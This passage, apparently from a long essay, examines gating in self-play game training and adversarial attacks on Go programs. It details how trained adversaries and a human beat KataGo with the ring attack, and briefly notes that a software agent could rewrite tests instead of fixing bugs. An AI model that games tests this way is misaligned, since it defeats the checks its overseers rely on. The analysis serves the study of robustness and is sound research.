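| Rotations and reflections of the board | Used | Not used |
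| Search settings | Tuned for Go | Shared by all three games |

AlphaZero used about twice as many simulations in total as AlphaGo Zero and trained on twice as many positions, but it did not use the rotations and reflections that gave AlphaGo Zero eight versions of every position. Nobody can tell from the final score how much each difference contributed. A score of 60–40 is also compatible with a true win rate from about 50% to 69%. Silver and colleagues conclude that a general method can match one that exploits the symmetries of the Go board, and they do not present the result as a test of gating.

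### The search for a controlled comparison

A proper test of the gate would be to train the same program several times with it and several times without it, changing nothing else. Wu ran similar experiments on KataGo, removing one component at a time from otherwise identical two-day runs, but none of the runs removed the gate. In the run without the extra training targets for score and territory, the program needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

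West and colleagues trained programs with and without a gate on a version of Racing Kings, a chess variant in which the first king to reach the far side of the board wins. Each gating match continued until a 95% confidence interval for the win rate lay entirely above or below 50%, or until the interval was narrower than ten percentage points, in which case the incumbent stayed. But the experiment didn't compare gated programs with ungated ones. It compared training on whole games with training on endings first, separately for each group. Endings-first training was faster early on in both.

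West and colleagues report that, without a gate, the program that began its training with endings lost some strength partway through and then recovered. They describe no such loss in the gated program, which followed the same schedule. The gate may have prevented the loss, but they suspect that the last changes in the schedule caused it. They also combined only three runs for each curve.

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (*SAI*, 2019) also tried both approaches with SAI, a Go program based on Leela Zero. They trained it twice from random play on a 9 by 9 board. In the first run, every new network automatically replaced the last. In the second, they saved ten networks in each training round, played each against the current one, and promoted the best performer. They were unsure whether this improved learning, but it seemed to reduce the swings in strength between networks. They also changed other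 training settings several times during both runs, so this is more an observation than a measured effect.

### What later projects did

Developers of later programs chose very different conditions for letting a new network generate training games:

| Program | Condition |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | More than 55% of 400 games |
| KataGo, 2019 | At least half of 200 games |
| Leela Chess Zero, March 2018 | At most 50 Elo points weaker (a score of about 43%) |
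| Leela Chess Zero, April 2018 | At most 150 Elo points weaker (about 30%) |
| SAI, late 2019 | Best of about ten new networks, even if it scores below 50% |
| AlphaZero | None |

KataGo has a second protection against bad updates. Wu's training program saves the network's parameters at regular intervals and builds each candidate from a weighted average of recent copies, so an unlucky change in one copy has less effect on the candidate. This averaging probably prevents some weak candidates that a gate would otherwise have to reject after a match.

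KataGo later made the gate optional. *Selfplay Training*, its guide for people who want to train their own networks, says that the loop works "perfectly fine without it" and that leaving it out saves computing power. The guide still recommends a gate early on, when it can help to find programming errors and confirm that the network is getting stronger. The saving is small in a large project. In its 2020 run, KataGo used two of about 46 graphics processors for gating games.

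The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero argued at length about gating in March and April 2018. Linscott had announced that the project would drop its 55% threshold and promote any network measured at no more than 50 points below the current one. He called this "basically 'always-promote'" with a safeguard against large setbacks.

A participant, jkiliani, gave the main arguments for the change. A small measured loss may only be bad luck, and a network learns faster if it soon plays the moves it has just been trained to prefer. Strict gating could also trap the program in a local optimum, where every small change makes it weaker even though a larger change would make it much stronger. Another participant, kostuek, compared the network to a climber who can see only a short distance and has to walk downhill to reach a higher peak. The safeguard would still stop a network that had a serious bug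 or had overfitted, meaning it had learned the stored games too closely and played worse in new ones.

GK, one of the critics, pointed out that the project had just accepted three networks with measured losses of 46, 28 and 18 points, a total of 92, though it would have rejected a single network that lost 56. If each match had about 500 independent games, luck could explain the two smaller losses but could hardly explain the total. However, the repeated openings made the games less independent, which weakens this evidence.

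Lyudmil Antonov compared the policy to letting organisms with harmful mutations survive. He saw three long dips in the project's rating graph and estimated that the program had needed about 30 networks to get back to its earlier level. He also admitted that the slowdown had begun before the new rule. Dorus Peelen replied that networks are "trained", not "bred". Mutations are random, but training steps are based on the search's choices, so a series of steps tends to lead in the right direction even if some make the network temporarily weaker.

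Peelen also proposed that the project use a strict test to choose its strongest network for play, but let nearly every network produce training games. AlphaGo Zero's gate makes both decisions with one test, even though a network that is slightly weaker now may be the better one to continue training with.

On 7 April, a user asked why network 102 was in use when it had measured over 100 points weaker than network 101. Linscott answered that he had lowered the limit to −150 because the test games usually followed a single opening and did not represent the networks' general strength. The volunteers never ran the strict and loose rules side by side, so their experience cannot show which works better.

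The SAI project's wiki, SAI (2019), reports that training without a gate was quite robust but that the networks' strength oscillated. As a compromise, the program trains about ten networks in each round, plays each against the current one in a 50-game match, and promotes the best. The developers do not expect this to identify the strongest of the ten, and only want to avoid the very bad ones.

Matches of 50 games are long enough for that purpose but too short to measure progress. If all ten networks were as strong as the current one, the highest-scoring one would still average about 61% by chance. SAI's developers measure progress in additional matches against networks from several earlier rounds and, every fourth round, against a panel of 16. The promotion matches alone take 500 games per round, compared with about 5,000 for self-play, so even a lenient gate can add noticeably to the computation.

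A gate may be more useful when training and testing have different goals. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a Go program that learned to maximise its margin of victory but had to win at least 55% of 400 games to replace the current version. Such a program could learn to win by more points without winning more often, and a match would detect this even if the training loss kept falling.

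### Programs that relied more on match results

In AlphaZero, the result of each game enters the loss function directly. Samuel's 1959 checkers program used results differently. Its scoring formula added up 16 features of the position, such as mobility, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a fixed term for the number of pieces. The learning player, Alpha, compared the score it had given a position with the score it got by looking several moves further ahead, then adjusted the coefficients to bring the first score closer to the second. It also regularly replaced features that seemed unhelpful with others from a reserve list of 22.

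This resembles how AlphaZero used its search almost sixty years later. However, the final result of a game decided only whether Beta received Alpha's formula or Alpha got a black mark, and did not enter these adjustments. The drastic change after three black marks was to set Alpha's largest coefficient to zero. Samuel wanted this to free the program from local optima, which Leela Chess Zero's volunteers hoped to avoid by accepting weaker networks. The program learned to play better than Samuel in eight to ten hours of machine time, but he did not separate the effect of the matches from that of the look-ahead.

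*Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) describes a backgammon program that improved only through matches. It used a network with about 4,000 parameters, all set to zero at the start. To choose a move, the program evaluated the position after every legal move and took the highest value. It created a challenger by adding small random numbers to the current champion's parameters, without calculating how they should change, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won, the program changed the champion's parameters. This method is called hill-climbing because it tries steps at random and keeps those that seem to lead upwards.

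In Pollack and Blair's first version, a challenger that won more than half of the games replaced the champion completely. The networks improved quickly at first but then became mediocre. Pollack and Blair thought this happened because it can take hundreds of games to tell two similar players apart, so a challenger could replace a well-tested champion by luck. Even over 100 games, a challenger with a true win rate of 48% would win more than half about 31% of the time. They later moved the champion's parameters only slightly towards those of a successful challenger, which reduced the harm from a lucky win.

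Hill-climbing also gets very little information from each match, which shows only whether changing thousands of parameters at once seemed to help. AlphaZero's optimiser calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, using 4,096 positions at a time.

Pollack and Blair were surprised that such a weak method worked, and credited the way self-play in backgammon keeps two players from settling into poor strategies together. Gerald Tesauro disputed how well it had worked. In 1992, he had trained backgammon networks by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each forecast of the result towards later forecasts and finally towards the result itself. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, he tested these networks against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program, and found that they did substantially better than the hill-climber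 had. He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear approximation to good play, in which each feature of a position has a fixed weight regardless of the other features. His attempts to repeat the experiment supported this explanation.

Pollack and Blair's hill-climbing program improved only because challengers had to win a match. If it had accepted every challenger, it would have drifted at random, because a random change to a working network is more likely to harm it than to help. AlphaZero's search and game results give every update a direction, so a gate can at most keep some of the bad updates out of self-play. AlphaZero's next training steps can also correct a bad update, while the hill-climber keeps a harmful change until another random change happens to undo it and wins its match.

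## When beating the predecessor does not mean being stronger

Luck and the arithmetic of Elo ratings can make a series of gating matches look better than it is. But even if no win is due to luck, the last player may be no stronger than the first. Whether this happens depends on the game and the players.

### Transitive and cyclic games

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game by a function φ(v, w), the advantage of player v over player w. One simple choice is v's win rate against w minus 50%, so a 70% win rate is an advantage of 20 percentage points. One player's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v).

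They call a game transitive if every player has a rating f such that

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

This definition of transitivity is stricter than the usual one, which requires only that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Here A's advantage over C must also equal the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C, as Elo's formula assumes for the logarithm of the odds. A game is cyclic if each player's advantages over all the others average zero, so that losses to some players offset wins against others.

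Few games are purely one or the other, but Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. For a small group of players, simple arithmetic gives the two parts. Suppose A wins 70% of its games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 55% against A. A's advantages are 0 over itself, +20 over B and −5 over C, an average of +5, which is its rating. In the same way, B gets 0 and C gets −5. The differences between these ratings are the transitive part, and the rest is cyclic:

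| Match | Advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| B over C | +20 | +5 | +15 |
| A over C | −5 | +10 | −15 |

A is slightly better than B on average, and B slightly better than C, but a larger cyclic effect decides the matches, so A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. If C is the incumbent, B will almost certainly pass a 400-game gate with a 55% threshold, and A will then almost certainly pass against B. If C is then tested against A, it passes about half the time and becomes the incumbent again, even though it is the weakest of the three on average.

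The split depends on which players are in the group. A and B alone cannot form a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a player who seems to be dominated may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has observed. A gating series does not rule this out, because it only compares consecutive players.

### Rock-paper-scissors at the gate

If the incumbent always plays rock, a candidate that always plays paper wins all 400 games and replaces it. A scissors player then beats the paper player 400–0 and replaces it. A rock player beats the scissors player by the same score, so after three promotions the program always plays rock again.

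The same problem arises with less rigid players, such as three who each choose a different favourite sign 60% of the time and the other two signs 20% each. If draws count as half a win, the player who favours paper scores 58% against the one who favours rock, and the other two pairings work the same way. Each challenger has about a 92% chance of passing a 400-game gate. A 58% score corresponds to a 56-point Elo lead, so 30 promotions would add almost 1,700 points to the rating graph and end with the original player.

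A player that chooses rock, paper and scissors at random, each equally often, would be a real improvement, because no opponent can beat it on average. But it would also only break even against every opponent, including its predecessor, so it would pass the gate less than 1% of the time.

The gate does not measure a player's *exploitability*, which is how much better the opponent best suited to beat that player scores against it than against perfect play. An opponent who always plays paper scores 70% against the player who favours rock, so that player's exploitability is 20 percentage points. The player who chooses evenly has an exploitability of zero, yet the gate in this example almost always rejects that player and keeps promoting exploitable ones.

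Balduzzi and colleagues trace the problem to self-play's assumption that a player who beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. They instead train a population of players and choose opponents from it according to who beats whom. They tested this on two highly cyclic games in which players divide limited resources between several contests, such as troops between battlefields. The population methods did far better than self-play.

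### The spinning-top hypothesis

Go differs from rock-paper-scissors because it has a perfect way to play, even though nobody knows what it is. If two players swap colours after each game, a perfect player scores at least 50% against anyone. Since nobody beats it overall, any cycles in Go must be among imperfect players.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that many games people enjoy have a common shape. Its height represents general strength, and its width represents how much players at that strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle, where many styles each have their own strengths and weaknesses. It narrows towards the top because strong players have fewer weaknesses to exploit, and towards the bottom because few strategies lose to nearly everything.

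"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that, at middling levels of skill, a game can have a huge number of strategies whose wins against one another form cycles. In a Go version of the argument, each program in a large set has its own number, which it encodes in its opening moves while the game is still undecided. Once both numbers are on the board, the programs check a shared table to see which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins, including one enormous cycle in which each program beats the next and the last beats the first.

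The cycle can be longer when the players can exchange more information before the result is settled. If each can send n bits, the game can contain a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern of wins among 47 strategies. In Go, the players can send at least 1,000 bits using half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, a number with 302 digits.

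These programs are very weak, since they spend much of the game sending signals and then often lose on purpose. There is no obvious reason why self-play would produce them. The proof shows that long cycles exist in Go, but not that training will encounter them or that they disappear near the top. Czarnecki and colleagues base their claim about the overall shape on measurements in nine games. They sorted the available players into clusters by strength, used the size of each cluster to measure cycling, and found the spinning-top shape.

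Bertrand and colleagues found no cycles in chess data among strong players who had met often, which is also consistent with a narrow top. But these players were trying to play well in general, so the data can't rule out an opponent who plays badly against everyone except one strong player.

The hypothesis also affects how many opponents a candidate should face. In a simplified version of it, Czarnecki and colleagues divide players into layers, where everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one and cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a candidate must beat every member of a panel before it can replace one of them. They prove that training will keep progressing to the top if the panel is at least as large as the lowest layer its members come from. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a panel with one player for each sign would reject another rock player, because it cannot beat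 paper. If the hypothesis is right, a small panel is enough near the top of Go, but at middling levels of skill no panel could be large enough to give this guarantee, and AlphaGo Zero's gate is a panel of only one.

### AlphaStar's league

Hidden information and simultaneous moves make cycles more likely in StarCraft II. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the game, in a large league of players that kept earlier versions as opponents. The league also included *exploiters*, players trained to find weaknesses in the main players, and the main players then had to learn to counter these exploiters.

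An exploiter can beat its target without being good at the game. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a program trained to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that happens to work against them, citing AlphaStar's exploiters as an example. This did no harm in AlphaStar's league, where exploiters only had to provide useful training games. In a gating match, the same win would make the exploiter the new incumbent.

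### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

There were reasons to expect a strong Go program to have no weakness that a poor player could exploit. Researchers have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to an unexploitable player. KataGo had also played tens of millions of games against opponents playing to win. And if the spinning-top model of games is right, a player that strong should meet few cycles.

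Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could only make legal moves. During training, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

The adversary's network started with random parameters, like AlphaGo Zero's, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way the player would. The adversary's search instead took the opponent's moves from KataGo's network, so it could look for plans that worked only because KataGo responded badly.

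A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn very little. Wang and colleagues therefore began training their adversary against an early KataGo checkpoint that used no search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a set threshold, they moved to a later checkpoint, and eventually they gave KataGo more and more search.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when this was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

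They repeated the attack on the patched KataGo and got a second adversary with a different method. Its training took about 2,223 days of computing on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It examined only 600 positions per move, known as visits, but did very well against a KataGo that examined far more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
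| No search (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version at the same setting, so the patch did not cause KataGo's losses. At ten million visits, KataGo can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games and is compatible with a true win rate between about 58% and 84%, but even 58% would pass AlphaGo Zero's threshold.

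The adversary wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. In Go, a connected group stays on the board as long as it has at least one *liberty*, an empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring if it detected the danger in time, but its network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

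The adversary is a poor player against anyone who does not make this mistake, and it loses even to amateurs. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateurs, and the amateurs beat the adversary.

A gate that compared the adversary with KataGo would promote the adversary. It should win about 383 of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more than the 221 it needs. According to Elo's formula, it would be about 540 points stronger. KataGo could not win its place back, because it would lose the return match as well. But the adversary would do much worse than KataGo against an amateur.

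In practice, an ordinary gate would not face this choice, because its candidates come from self-play rather than from training against a frozen opponent. But the adversary shows that a weak player can beat a very strong one by a huge and statistically certain margin. A stricter threshold or a longer match would not screen out such a player.

### What the adversary does to the spinning top

Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the view that strong play in Go is mostly transitive. In the layered model, everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one, so all the members of a cycle must be in the same layer. KataGo would then have to share a layer with the adversary and with the amateurs who beat the adversary, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

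The spinning-top hypothesis could still be right if KataGo is not close to perfect play, which is the highest point of the shape. Nobody knows how close it is. This defence is consistent with the match results, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful for deciding whether a gate is safe. If a program can beat every professional and still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where cycles are common, developers cannot infer from its strength that cycles are no longer a risk.

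The adversary could also beat programs other than KataGo. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, although its search wrongly assumed that both would play like KataGo. These rates are low, but surprisingly high for a player that loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on an online server, and also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones, an enormous head start. Other people have used the method to beat several more top Go programs.

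### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began to address the weakness in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. They later added more examples and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network playing with 32 visits per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, and it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

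In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other kinds of repair. For one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the other, they built a new Go program with a different type of network.

That experiment tested a possible explanation for the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points on the board. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe. Such a method might add up liberties by passing a count from stone to stone. Around a large ring, the count could return to its starting point and include the same liberties twice. Tseng and colleagues instead used a *vision transformer*, which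 can combine information from distant parts of the board directly.

All three repairs failed against newly trained adversaries:

| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
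| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of its own research. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the repairs. The repairs made attacks require more computing, and more search usually helped the defending programs. But Tseng and colleagues always found a successful attack, often with a small fraction of the computing used to train the program they were attacking.

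The nine-round contest shows the limits of testing a player against all its past opponents. With 16 or more visits per move, the last KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, so it would have passed such a test. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing, then won 81% of their games at 512 visits. It used another version of the ring attack, which looks almost the same to a person as earlier versions.

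In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains why there are so many versions. The ring can be large or small, the stones inside it may be safe or in danger, and each group can have a different number of liberties. What the network learns about one combination does not carry over well to the others. An adversary tends to settle on one combination that works, so fixing that one leaves many others unfixed.

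In the "gift" attack in the table, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and expects to take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Wu found that changing this rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same shape is usually harmless in real games, so he thinks the network learned to ignore the rare case where the rule matters. The whole mistake takes only two or three moves, so the search can find it more easily than the danger to a large ring.

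The transformer result suggests that convolution is not the main cause, although a much larger transformer might do better. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that combining convolution with a transformer reduced the attack's average success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, that test used known ring positions, and a fixed attack is much easier to resist than an adversary that can keep training. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may have little reason to explore unfamiliar positions.

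KataGo used strong new networks in the spring of 2026 and began switching its self-play to transformers on 25 August. Nobody seems to have published an attack trained against these networks or those of 2025, so how exploitable they are is unknown. They may be harder to beat after several more years of training, but the earlier transformer gives little reason to think that the new design alone will protect them. KataGo's official rating graph can't show whether they are exploitable either. The project uses a variety of networks in its rating games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but they are all KataGo networks and may share the same weakness.

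### Why a gate would miss the flaw

A match between two versions of KataGo could expose the flaw only if one of them set up a dangerous ring and then captured it, which neither did. An attack that worked against the strongest KataGo also worked against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through its training, so the weakness was probably present for most of the run. The candidate and the incumbent therefore misjudged the same positions.

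Even fixing the flaw would barely have improved a candidate's result in a gating match. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one game in a thousand, and the improved candidate wins all of those games instead of half. Its overall win rate rises from 50% to 50.05%. It would take about 16 million games to detect that advantage as reliably as a 6,400-game match detects a win rate of 52.5%. A 400-game match would usually contain no such ring.

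Opponents from outside the project might not have exposed the weakness, because Leela Zero and ELF share it. Longer searches reduce the weakness but do not remove it. Only an opponent that was looking for it would have exposed it reliably.

Training an opponent to exploit the player can serve as an acceptance test. If the opponent wins 95.7% of its games, the player's exploitability is at least 45.7 percentage points, and it may be higher because a better opponent could exist. For the same reason, an unsuccessful attack does not prove that the player is safe. Timbers's team used a similar method against a copy of AlphaZero and won 90% of games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move.

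The test also takes a lot of computing. One attack used 14% as much as training KataGo, so seven would use about as much as the training itself. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Developers could use such a test on a major release, but not on hundreds of checkpoints. They might save computing by training each new adversary from the previous one, though one trained from scratch is more likely to find a different weakness.

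### Is KataGo still superhuman?

There is good evidence that KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go. ELF won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and KataGo beat ELF. Inferring that KataGo would beat those professionals assumes that wins are transitive, which is reasonable for players who are all trying to play well against anyone.

A match in July 2026 gives a more direct idea of the gap. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap. Observers had expected him to lose. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones were worth about 17 points at the start. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and was not allowed to calculate during his turns.

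Shin won two of the three games, by 4.5 and 11.5 points, without using the ring attack. He tried to keep his early lead by avoiding complicated fights. Three games are too few to measure the gap accurately, and KataGo could have been given more time. The result suggests that the best human can sometimes beat KataGo with a small head start, but not that he could beat it on equal terms.

Shin needed two extra stones to win with ordinary play, whereas Pelrine gave KataGo nine and won with the ring attack. People might have hidden weaknesses too, and no human champion has ever faced an opponent that practised for millions of games against a perfect copy of them. But Pelrine did not need the adversary's help during his games, and a novice can learn to defend against the attack after a short explanation, while KataGo failed to learn a general defence even after training on many examples.

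The results against professionals support the claim that KataGo is stronger than people in ordinary play, but the adversary's results suggest that an opponent who knows its weaknesses can beat it easily. Which of these matters more depends on how people use the program. Someone analysing a professional game can mostly rely on KataGo's strength, while anyone betting on it against strangers has reason to worry about its weaknesses, since an opponent can download a copy and practise exploiting them.

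## What the rules of a game supply

The ring attack fools KataGo's network but cannot change the score, so the program loses however confident its forecast was. Match results can replace understanding only if something other than the players decides who won, which is the fourth premise of the argument from results. The rules of Go do this, and they also help a gate in less obvious ways.

### The knowledge built into AlphaGo Zero

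Silver and colleagues list everything about Go that they gave AlphaGo Zero, so that readers can see what someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game. The list has four items:

- the rules, which the search uses to work out new positions, find the legal moves and score finished games
- Tromp-Taylor scoring in training and inside the search, and Chinese rules in tournament and evaluation games
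- the 19 by 19 grid, which the layout of the network's input matches
- the symmetry of the board under rotation, reflection and (apart from White's compensation) a swap of colours

The last two items only make learning easier, and AlphaZero later did not use the rotations and reflections. The list contains no advice on how to play. Earlier programs all had a rule against filling in their own eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn to avoid this.

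Some of Go's advantages are missing from the list because nobody had to program them. Games take few resources to play, the program can always play a copy of itself, and winning is exactly what people want a Go program to do.

### A verdict the players cannot touch

*The game of Go* sets out the Tromp-Taylor rules in ten short statements. They define a player's territory as the empty points that connect only to that player's stones. Applying this definition requires no judgement, so a player can affect the result only by placing stones or passing.

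Software tasks often lack this protection. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a language model to insert bugs into real programs and then repair them. A repair counts as successful if it passes the tests, but the model can edit the project's files, including the tests. Wei and colleagues therefore restore the original test files before running the tests, and delete the project's version history, where the model might find the code as it was before the bug. Without such precautions, a gate could promote a candidate that rewrote the tests over one that fixed the bugs.

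The harm from wrong verdicts depends on whether they favour one side. These are the chances of passing AlphaGo Zero's gate with different kinds of error:

| Verdicts | True win rate 47.5% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 10% reversed at random | 0.2% | 2% | 88% |
| 25% reversed at random | 0.5% | 2% | 48% |
| 10% of the candidate's losses counted as wins | 17% | 48% | Over 99.9% |

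Random errors make the gate miss more improvements, but they hardly help weak candidates. A small bias towards the candidate is much worse. If it raises an equal player's recorded win rate to 55%, that player passes about half the time, and playing more games does not correct this.

### Choosing how to count

Tromp-Taylor scoring counts every stone left on the board, including "dead" ones that the opponent could easily capture. Human players seldom bother to capture such stones. Instead, they agree on which ones are dead and remove them before counting. When players on the Go server KGS disagree, a neutral third player settles the dispute under one set of rules. Under the server's Chinese rules, the two players resume the game and play the position out.

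Playing on works under Chinese rules because a player's own stones count as much as the empty points they surround, so a player can fill in their own territory to capture stones without losing points. Japanese rules count only empty territory and captured stones, so the same moves can lose points and change the result they were meant to settle. Chen (2011), in *The History of Go Rules*, acknowledges that the Japanese method has logical flaws but says most people still prefer it because it is simple and practical. Chen helped write China's 2002 rules, which count both stones and territory.

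David Wu wanted KataGo to learn a close equivalent of the Japanese rules through self-play, with no referee. In a forum thread called *The most convenient computer territory scoring rules*, he reports that he started from a version by Bill Spight and still found ambiguities and unusual cases to resolve. KataGo's published rules add two phases after normal play. In the second, players get one point for each move, which makes up for the territory they fill while capturing dead stones.

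A few rare positions still get a different result than a human referee would give. Wu also had to correct a mismatch in the first version around the start of 2021. He warns that networks trained under the old rules may misjudge the affected positions, because the correction changed the right answer in them.

AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring but played its evaluation games under a different scoring method. The difference should rarely have changed the winner. A program trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring has a reason to capture its opponent's dead stones before it passes, because they would otherwise count for the opponent. Once those stones are gone, the two methods nearly always give the same winner. The passing trick against KataGo worked because the game ended while the two methods still gave different winners.

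The compensation for White is also a human choice, and it can decide a game. Silver and colleagues describe a self-play game, from the 70th hour of training, that White won by half a point. With one point less compensation, the same moves would have given Black the win.

The result in Go therefore depends on the scoring method and compensation that people chose. But they made these choices before the match and applied them to both players, so nobody could pick a scoring method after seeing a surprising game.

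### When the program decides the result

Resignation is an exception, because the program's own forecast ends the game. If AlphaGo Zero wrongly gave up on a certain type of position, it would record every such game as a loss. Training on these losses would lower its forecast for such positions further, and it would resign them more readily. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its self-play games to the end without resigning, and any wins from positions it would otherwise have resigned could correct the forecast.

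The 5% limit on wrong resignations keeps the damage small. One game in ten was played out, and even if all the others in the three-day run had ended in resignation, at most about 220,000 of the 4.9 million results would have been wrong. The network also becomes slightly too pessimistic about positions that are nearly lost anyway. If the program would really win 5% of the time from the positions where it resigns, the correct forecast for them is −0.9. A resigned game records −1, so with one game in ten played out, the recorded results average −0.99.

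The check can miss winnable positions, because the program plays both sides of the games it finishes and a position counts as winnable only if the program goes on to win it. If neither side finds a way to capture a large ring, the side that could have captured it loses, and the check records that resigning would have been correct.

### A verdict that is also the goal

A gate could have used a measure other than winning, such as the number of stones captured. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played much like a human beginner and focused greedily on capturing stones. A gate based on captures might have accepted players with this style and later rejected better players that gave up stones for territory. Captures would have been the wrong measure, even though the rules would still have determined their number exactly and neither player could have tampered with the count.

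In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) gives a more general account of this problem. He divides self-improvement among a generator that produces attempts, a verifier that scores them and an updater that uses the scores to change the program. He then derives a condition under which the program is expected to improve. Roughly, the condition is that the verifier's scores follow real ability closely enough to outweigh the noise in the attempts and the scores, and that each update is small enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a program that fails it might still improve.

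Chojecki also describes how the link between a stand-in measure and real ability can weaken as a program optimises for the measure. A gate makes this more likely by repeatedly promoting whichever player scores higher. Counting captures might work for the first few promotions, because a player that never captures anything is probably very weak, but it would become less useful as the players improved.

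Chojecki calls Go's rules a "noiseless, ground-truth verifier" that open-ended tasks lack. He advises developers to strengthen the verifier before the generator when training stalls. The rules do determine the result of a finished game without noise, but the gate's estimate of a player's strength is still noisy because it rests on only 400 games.

### MuZero and learned rules

AlphaGo Zero also uses the rules to look ahead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues identify three uses of the rules in its search: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves and recognising the end of the game. They replaced all three with a learned model in MuZero, which DeepMind developed after AlphaZero.

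The first part of MuZero's network turns the board into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second part uses this state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and the reward. A third part supplies the usual move probabilities and forecast of the result. In training, MuZero follows five moves from a recorded game and adjusts the network so that its predictions match the search probabilities and results from that game. The hidden states don't have to resemble a board, as long as they lead to good predictions.

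The search can therefore consider illegal moves, or continue after the game has ended. In practice the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues had to give the network the last 100 board positions, because some draws depend on what happened many moves earlier.

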